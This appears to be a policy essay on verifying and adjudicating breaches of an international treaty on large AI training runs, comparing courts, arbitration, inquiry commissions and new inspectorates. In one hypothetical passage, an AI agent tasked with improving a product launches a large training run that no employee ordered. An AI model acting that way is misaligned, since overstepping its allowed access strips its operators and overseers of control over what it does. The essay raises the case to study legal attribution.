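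Suppose the judges are 80% sure of the run. If they are only 40% sure that officials directed it, the charge that B carried out the run has a 32% chance of being true. Suppose they are also 85% sure that B should have known of the risk, and 95% sure of each of the last two steps. The charge of failing to prevent the run then has a 61% chance of being true, despite its extra steps. (Both figures treat the steps as independent.)

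A could make the third step much easier by sending B a dated warning that names the site, because B could then hardly claim it didn't know. However, the warning has to arrive while B can still act, and it may reveal what A's satellites or sources can see.

In its judgment on Myanmar, the Court upheld both kinds of charge. According to the IIMM, it found that Myanmar's own forces had committed genocide and that Myanmar had failed to prevent and punish genocide by individuals acting alongside them. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* reports the Court's finding that Myanmar had done nothing to hold back civilians who joined the attacks. The judges split nine to six on both genocide and prevention, but eleven to four on punishment, so at least two of the judges who were not convinced of genocide must have agreed that Myanmar had failed in its duty to punish. An AI treaty could include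 a similar duty to investigate credible reports of secret runs, which B could breach even if nobody ever proved that the run took place.

It is less clear whether A must prove the run to win on prevention. In 2007 the Court said that a state is responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide then takes place. Pavlopoulos (2026) writes in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide* that the Court recognises that a state may break the duty when there is a serious risk of genocide. If judges read an AI treaty that way, A could drop its second step and argue only that B had ignored an obvious danger. The treaty's drafters should settle the point, since A is most likely to fail at the second step.

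#### Weak regulators and cheats

The main objection to this duty is that it punishes weak regulators along with cheats. A government with two officials to watch forty data centres may break it without wanting a secret run to happen, and the words "should have known" give that government little protection.

Due diligence varies with a state's means. In the Bosnian case, the Court looked at each state's capacity to influence events. But too much allowance for weak states would attract companies that want to avoid inspection. The seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea had that danger in mind in 2011, when it advised that rich and poor states sponsoring deep-sea mining have the same general responsibilities. Even a poor government would also find it hard to overlook a large training run entirely, because the site uses as much power as a town, and whoever connects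 it can ask what the power is for.

The duty may be too lenient on governments that cheat. A government that secretly ordered the run would much rather have judges find it careless than dishonest. So a first failure might lead to help with inspections and a deadline for improvement, while a second failure after a specific warning should bring much the same response as a deliberate breach.

### Four hard cases

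A state-funded laboratory that is part of B's science ministry is an organ of the state, so its training runs are B's even if the minister had forbidden them. A university laboratory funded by government grants usually isn't an organ, so the grant agreement becomes the main evidence. An agreement to pay for a model with 100 billion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, amounts to an order for a run of about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the agreement specified 10 trillion tokens and the laboratory doubled the figure on its own initiative, attribution is doubtful, because a state generally isn't responsible when outsiders carry out its lawful instructions unlawfully. But the ministry probably received progress reports, which would help A to show that B should have known about the change.

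Suppose a company from State C rents chips in a data centre in State B for a training run. The run isn't B's act merely because it happens on B's territory and uses B's electricity, and the data centre's owner may not know what its customer is doing. B can still regulate the owner. Luo (2026) notes that cloud and compute providers can identify customers, keep records, monitor some uses and restrict access. Luo suggests that a state could meet its own due diligence duty under international law by regulating these providers, but doesn't argue that the providers have such a duty themselves.

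The limit at which providers must report a customer would have to be much lower than the treaty's limit. If five front companies each rented 2,000 chips of the 2022 kind for 30 days, each would use only 60,000 chip-days, but the total would be 300,000, just enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP. If they used different providers, only a regulator with all the records could calculate that total. A could then reasonably ask whether B had ever collected the records.

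B's company might instead train M in State C, which has not joined the treaty. If B's officials directed the training run, it counts as B's conduct wherever it takes place. The contras and the Bosnian Serb army also acted outside the states accused of controlling them. If B's officials did not direct the run, a duty limited to B's territory would not apply, and C would have no duty under the treaty.

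A duty to prevent can apply abroad if its wording allows. The Court held that Serbia should have used its influence over the Bosnian Serbs to try to prevent the killings at Srebrenica, in Bosnia. B can't inspect a building in C, but it can license its own companies and demand their accounts. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the 290,000 chip-days needed for a run at the treaty's limit would cost about $14 million, and a regulator that read the accounts might notice a bill of that size.

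An AI agent is a program that can take actions by itself, such as renting computers. Suppose the company asks one to improve a product, and it starts a large training run that no employee ordered. Article 8 refers to a "person or group of persons" and doesn't mention software. It would be sensible to treat the agent as a tool of whoever operates it. If a ministry operates the agent, B should answer for the run as it would for an official who exceeded orders, since otherwise governments could escape responsibility by delegating to software. If a company operates it, the run remains private conduct, carried out without instructions from B's government.

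A would then have to rely on what B did before and after the run. Before the run, B could have required companies to limit their agents' spending and log what the agents do. Once B's officials learned of the run, any failure to report it would be their own. If B's army then took over M and kept its origin secret, A could also argue that B had adopted the run, although using a finished model is weaker evidence of adoption than ordering an unfinished run to continue.

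### Writing the problem out of the treaty

The International Law Commission's rules apply only where states haven't agreed on different ones. The Commission says a "specific undertaking or guarantee" can make a state responsible for people whose conduct would otherwise not count as its own. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 does this by making each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies.

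| What the treaty requires | What A must prove, besides the run | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Each party gives notice of its own runs | Officials ordered or controlled the run, and B gave no notice | Governments can work through companies |
| Each party ensures that companies on its territory report their runs | B did not take reasonable measures | The parties will argue about what was reasonable |
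| Each party gives notice of every run on its territory | B gave no notice | B can be in breach without knowing of the run |

Drafters who want the third rule should avoid the word "ensure". In its 2011 opinion, the seabed chamber read a state's duty to "ensure" that mining companies follow the rules as a duty to make its best efforts. If an AI agreement used the same word, B could argue that it had met its duty by trying, even if the company broke the rules.

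The third rule removes the need to attribute the conduct of the laboratory, the foreign customer or the agent to B, as long as the run took place in B. To cover runs in the third country too, drafters could borrow from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which applies safeguards to peaceful nuclear activities on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. They would still have to expressly include runs abroad by companies registered in B, because registration alone may not amount to control.

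Governments may hesitate to promise notice of runs they don't know about. The treaty could let B correct an innocent failure by giving notice within, say, 30 days of learning about the run, as long as B proved when it learned of it. To use this excuse, B would have to open its regulator's files, and A would no longer need to find an order that B may never have written down.

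## Which body could decide an AI dispute, and under which standard

Someone has to read State B's files and decide whether B broke the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten divide an international AI agreement into rules, an institution that enforces them and resolves disputes, and technical methods of checking compliance, but their paper covers only the technical methods. The institution matters as much, because one body could find a breach on evidence that another would find insufficient.

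The table compares the four existing bodies. The figures for inspectors and inspections come from *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, an analysis by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari published by Uppsala University.

| | International Court of Justice | Chemical weapons organisation | World Trade Organization panel | International Atomic Energy Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
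| Who can start a case | A state, if both sides have consented | Any party can demand a challenge inspection, and staff investigate reported attacks | Any member | The Agency's own inspectors |
| Access to sites | Only if the host cooperates | A legal right, though Syria obstructed it | None | Regular visits to declared sites, but states can obstruct others |
| Technical staff | None, but it can appoint experts | About 100 inspectors and a laboratory | None, but it can consult experts | Inspectors who carry out about 3,000 checks a year |
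| Standard of proof | Rises with the gravity of the charge, up to fully conclusive evidence | Reasonable grounds to believe | A prima facie case that the other side fails to rebut | None stated |
| Who decides on a breach | Judges | Member governments | Three panellists | A board of 35 governments |
| Time taken | Seven years for Myanmar | Nearly five years to name those responsible for Douma | Nine months at most on paper, about three years for modified crops | One year for North Korea, six for Iran |
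| Effect | Binding, but the Court has no police | Can cost a state its vote in the organisation | A recommendation to comply, which an appeal can now block | Can lead to a report to the Security Council |

An AI treaty would need both inspectors and independent decision-makers. Two of the four bodies have inspectors but leave governments to decide whether there was a breach, and the other two have independent decision-makers but no inspectors.

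### Judges and arbitrators

The Court's judgments are final and cannot be appealed, as Human Rights Watch's *International Court of Justice Judgment in Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) explains, but the losing state may still not accept them. The day after the ruling, Myanmar's government called it unfair and a "great disappointment", according to *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026).

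Myanmar's two requests for more time account for only about three months of the seven years, according to the chronology published by the IIMM. The Court took until 2022 to resolve Myanmar's objections to its authority, more than a year passed between Myanmar's last written submission and the hearings, and the judges then deliberated for almost ten months. They have yet to settle compensation. A case against State B would therefore last years even if State B cooperated.

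The Court's quickest useful act, an order to preserve evidence, came 73 days after The Gambia filed its case. In that time, the 100,000 chips in the earlier example could complete about 24 runs of 10^25 FLOP. The Court is better suited to legal questions that will still matter years later, such as whether two stages of training separated by a pause count as one run.

In an arbitration, the two states choose the decision-makers, the deadline and the standard of proof. They could appoint a computer scientist alongside two lawyers. Arbitration can be quick if both states want an answer. Sudan's government and the southern rebel movement agreed in July 2008 to arbitrate the boundaries of the Abyei region, and had a ruling a year later. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, an organisation in The Hague that administers such cases, has a rule for disputes about outer space that lets a tribunal appoint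 a confidentiality adviser. The adviser reads a secret document and answers the tribunal's questions about it without showing it to the other side or the arbitrators. This rule would suit documents such as B's training logs.

Arbitration also needs consent, but states can give it in advance by joining a treaty with an arbitration clause. The Philippines used such a clause in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea to bring a case against China in 2013. The tribunal appointed its own experts on coral reefs and ruled mostly for the Philippines in 2016. China refused to take part and rejected the ruling.

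### Five admirals and a fishing fleet

A commission of inquiry is a small group that two states appoint to establish the facts of one incident. The best-known one investigated an attack on British fishing boats at the Dogger Bank in the North Sea. On the night of 21 October 1904, Russian warships on their way to fight Japan mistook the boats for Japanese torpedo boats and fired on them for ten minutes or more, killing two fishermen and sinking a boat.

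France suggested an inquiry, using a procedure from the Hague Convention of 1899. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case*, Britain and Russia signed an agreement on 25 November assigning the inquiry to five admirals from the British, Russian, American, French and Austrian navies. The admirals reported 93 days later. Russia accepted the result and paid Britain about $300,000.

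Their report, reprinted in the U.S. State Department's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States* (1905), is unusually clear about how sure they were:

- All five agreed that the fishing boats had done nothing hostile.
- A majority found that no torpedo boats had been nearby, so the Russian admiral wasn't justified in opening fire. The Russian commissioner disagreed.
- Several shells had hit a Russian cruiser, the *Aurora*, which suggested that the flagship might first have fired on one of its own ships.
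- The commissioners lacked the information to explain why the firing to port had continued.

A panel on AI should write its findings in the same way. It might also copy the report's diplomatic last paragraph, in which the commissioners said their findings did not discredit the Russian admiral's humanity or military qualities. That statement is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report, but it probably helped Russia accept the report.

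An inquiry can also answer a single technical question. In March 1921 Germany and the Netherlands asked a commission what had sunk the Dutch steamer *Tubantia* five years earlier. Within eleven months, the International Commission of Inquiry (1922) found that a German torpedo had sunk the ship, but it left open whether the submarine's commander had hit it on purpose. Whether any run at a given site exceeded 10^25 FLOP is the same kind of question.

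States have rarely used this method. WorldCourts' *International Commissions of Inquiry* lists just five reports, the last from 1962. Both governments normally have to agree to an inquiry after the dispute has started, and under the Hague rules they can decide how to respond to its report. Russia was already fighting one war and had good reason to avoid another, but B may have no such reason, so the treaty would have to name the experts and make the inquiry compulsory in advance.

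### When only the two sides are in the room

The American and Soviet governments usually handled complaints about arms treaties in commissions made up of their own officials. UNIDIR (2019) credits these commissions with resolving many technical problems and finds that they work best when both sides want to avoid a political dispute.

Joint commissions work badly when one side doesn't cooperate. Either party to the 1987 INF Treaty could call a meeting of the treaty's commission, but it did not meet between 2003 and late 2016 (Reif, 2016, *U.S. to Press Russia on INF Dispute*). When it met that November to discuss Russia's alleged violation, it made no progress.

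New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, had a busier commission. By February 2023 it had met 19 times, and the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) describes how quickly this cooperation broke down. In November 2022 Russia postponed a session four days before it was due to begin, blaming the state of relations with Washington. Two months later the United States declared Russia in breach for refusing inspections and for missing the treaty's 45-day limit for holding the session. Russia then suspended its participation and accused the United States of breaches of its own. No neutral body was responsible for deciding who was right, so each government judged the other by a standard of its own choosing.

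A two-state arrangement is still the most likely outcome for the United States and China. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects a layered scheme, rather than a single treaty, to emerge over at least one to two years. Technical bodies would compare their evaluations of AI models, security and diplomatic officials would oversee them, and the two governments would add narrow confidence-building measures, starting with risks such as cyberattacks and the misuse of biology.

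The main practical obstacle it identifies is that no one has both authority and an understanding of the models. The American government's main centre for testing models has no regulatory powers. Its nearest Chinese counterpart is a network of institutes, and the network itself does no testing.

This is a plausible forecast, but the layers include nobody who could break a tie. If A's and B's experts interpreted a log differently, the question would go up to officials who may prefer to protect a trade deal. The two governments could fix this by agreeing now that any deadlock lasting 30 days goes to a panel like the one that investigated the Dogger Bank incident, with one expert from each side and three neutrals.

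### Designs for a new inspectorate

The most detailed draft is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. It is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI wants governments to prevent superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, until someone knows how to make it safe. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold at which A and B only have to give notice.

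Article III of the draft treaty creates an agency with its own technical staff and a council of 15 governments, including the Security Council's five permanent members. Under Article XI, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If that doesn't settle the matter, the council can decide by majority that the state broke the treaty. It can then call for sanctions or require the state to give up AI hardware. The draft sets no standard of proof for this decision.

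The chemical weapons treaty allows up to ten days for such an explanation. The commentary on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website justifies a five-day limit by the speed of digital developments, and suggests that even five days may be too long. It also mentions referring cases to the International Court of Justice, apparently as a feature of the chemical weapons treaty. Article XI doesn't provide for such referrals, so A couldn't rely on one.

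One provision would make A's job much easier by counting training that breaks the limits without permission as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove what the developer intended.

Article XII is much less satisfactory. It lets a single state sabotage or bomb another's AI hardware as a last resort if there is "credible evidence" of a forbidden project. A challenge inspection under the same draft requires "credible information", so the draft requires hardly more proof for an attack than for an inspection. The council reviews the attack only afterwards.

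MIRI reasons that superintelligence could kill everyone, so even a small chance of a breach can justify action. But a strike on a nuclear-armed state could also be catastrophic, and the invasion of Iraq shows how credible wrong intelligence can seem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's revised version, makes the fair point that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks necessary. But that doesn't mean the other parties should promise in advance, as they do in both versions, not to treat such an attack as a provocation.

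The revision also makes inspections harder to start. Its council begins with two members, the United States and China, and an inspection needs their consensus, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. MIRI's *Summary* suggests that the council could serve as "a neutral arbitrator". It might be neutral in a dispute between two smaller countries, but hardly in one between its own members. This is partly offset because each member runs its own verification programme and receives everything the technical staff collect.

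Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties with more members, an international body supplied the inspectors 47.4% of the time, about ten times the rate for two-state treaties. International bodies also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. These figures reflect what governments chose and don't measure how well each type of inspector detected cheating.

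Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically. They argue that states don't use formal challenge inspections when the violator has a great power as its patron, so inspections shouldn't depend on a state being willing to accuse. No state is known to have demanded a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty, so it's hard to tell whether the reason is patronage or something else, such as fear of exposing a source. An automatic trigger would help in either case.

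Some of this work could start without a treaty. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that nuclear inspectors use. The most feasible was a public database of company announcements, patents, research papers and chip shipments, modelled on one that the IAEA updates twice a day. Independent researchers could build it without any government's permission. Detailed hardware inventories scored low because they need a central body with the power to demand them.

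### A higher standard at each step

If the standard of proof depends on what follows from a finding, the earlier formula, F / (F + M), can set the threshold for each response. F is the harm from acting when no breach occurred, and M is the harm from missing a breach.

| Step | Standard | Cost of a mistake | Chance of a breach needed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal question, in private | Suspicion | 10 | 9% | The accuser or the inspectorate |
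| Inspection, in private | Reasonable grounds | 50 | 33% | The inspectorate's staff |
| Public finding, and sanctions based on it | Clear and convincing evidence | 300 | 75% | An expert panel for the finding, governments for the sanctions |

The costs are invented, but any figures that rise from step to step would put the thresholds in the same order.

The strongest argument for the scheme is that A usually can't get good evidence without an inspection, so requiring good evidence before any inspection would protect any party that hides its breach well. Because the scheme has several steps, weak evidence at one step can lead to better evidence at the next.

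Governments may treat an inspection as a verdict, whatever the treaty says, so the first two steps should stay private. Leaks would still happen, but a leaked inspection harms B less than a published finding.

#### Delay

Even a fast scheme may be too slow for a training run already under way. The treaty could let staff order a ten-day pause once they have reasonable grounds. At $2 an hour per chip, idling 20,000 chips for ten days would cost $9.6 million, which the inspectorate could repay if the suspicion proved false. That is a modest price to avoid choosing between a strike and a long wait. A pause would not help with sites that nobody has found.

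#### False alarms

Suppose B has 200 data centres, each with a power meter that gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. B would have about 73 false alarms a year. If a meter also detected one real secret run that year, an alarm chosen at random would have about a 1.4% chance of being the real one.

That is too low to justify an inspection or even a formal question. MIRI's draft allows 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, and false alarms at this rate would use them up in about 100 days. An automatic trigger should therefore lead only to a routine request for that day's logs, which places almost no burden on B. Repeated alarms at one site would justify a stronger response, unless the same harmless machine kept causing them.

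#### Great powers

Under the chemical weapons treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's council objects. MIRI's first draft bases its challenge inspections on that treaty but requires a majority of its own 15-member council to vote in favour. The draft doesn't bar an accused state on the council from voting, so that state could block an inspection if seven other members voted no or stayed away. The accused state must also approve the inspectors.

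An AI treaty should keep the original default and have the parties approve a list of inspectors before any dispute. These rules would not force a great power to admit inspectors, but it would have to refuse in its own name rather than rely on a vote. The refusal would itself be a breach, and proving it would not require a technical expert.

#### Independent experts

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies. MIRI estimates that those companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers in all, perhaps a few hundred of whom are critical to the most advanced work.

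Paying experts would be easier than finding people who know the work but hold no shares in the companies and don't hope to return to them. A hundred experts at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, less than the chip rental for four runs at the treaty's limit. Long contracts and a ban on owning AI shares would help keep experts independent, but would also deter some good candidates. Governments also have some expertise. According to the Asia Society, American nuclear laboratories have run classified tests of Anthropic's models since 2024.

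The inspectorate needs its scarce top engineers for the logs and the replays, but not for every job. Accountants can check rental bills, and former police officers may be better than engineers at interviewing staff. A panel that includes one expert from each side can tolerate some bias as long as neutrals hold the majority.

### A against B, day by day

A now has satellite pictures, records of chip purchases and an engineer who worked at the site. The starting chance of a breach is 5%, as in the earlier examples. The other percentages are also illustrative and assume that each new piece of evidence is independent of the last.

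| Day | What happens | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A sends a private question with the pictures and purchase records, which triple the odds. B must now preserve its logs | 14% |
| 2 | B acknowledges the question | 14% |
| 5 | B replies that the site is military and ran many small jobs, but sends no records | 14% |
| 8 | Two cleared experts question the engineer, whose dated messages describe one continuous run. This multiplies the odds by ten | 61% |
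| 9 | Staff order an inspection, and governments have 12 hours to block it | 61% |
| 10 | Inspectors enter, seal the machines and copy the logs | 61% |
| 30 | The logs and several replayed stretches of training point to one run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, multiplying the odds by 20. B receives a draft finding | 97% |
| 45 | B's time to reply ends | 97% |
| 60 | The panel publishes its finding, with a separate grade for each fact | 97% |

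The panel would not rule on whether the company copied A's model, because this treaty has no rule against it.

If A refuses to let anyone question the engineer, the chance stays at 14% and the case stops on day 8, with B having faced only an awkward question.

B might instead refuse the inspectors entry on day 10, even though they offer to read only the size of the largest run. The panel could find at once that B had breached its duty to give access. In the earlier example, refusing such a narrow request multiplied the odds by nine, which here would raise the chance of a secret run from 61% to 93%. The panel could then find against B on the run as well, but it should publish the two findings separately, because it would be certain of the refusal but only inferring the run.

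The same dispute would end differently elsewhere.

| Body | Where A's case would probably end | Time |
|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice | An order to preserve the logs, then a judgment that depends on whether B produces them | Months for the order, years for the judgment |
| Arbitral tribunal | A ruling on the size of the run, if B takes part and shows its logs to a confidentiality adviser | One to four years |
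| Commission of inquiry | A report on the facts, if B agrees to an inquiry, with no order to do anything | Three months to a year |
| Two-state commission | An accusation, a denial and perhaps a counter-accusation | No fixed end |
| New inspectorate | A finding about the run or about refused access | About two months |

The inspectorate does best in this example partly because it has powers that no government has yet agreed to. If A and B were the United States and China, they would be more likely to accept a two-state commission with a neutral panel for deadlocks. The panel could use the same steps and standards, but without its own inspectors it would depend on B to supply the logs. B could still stall, but a fixed deadline for producing the logs would at least let the panel record a breach if B missed it.
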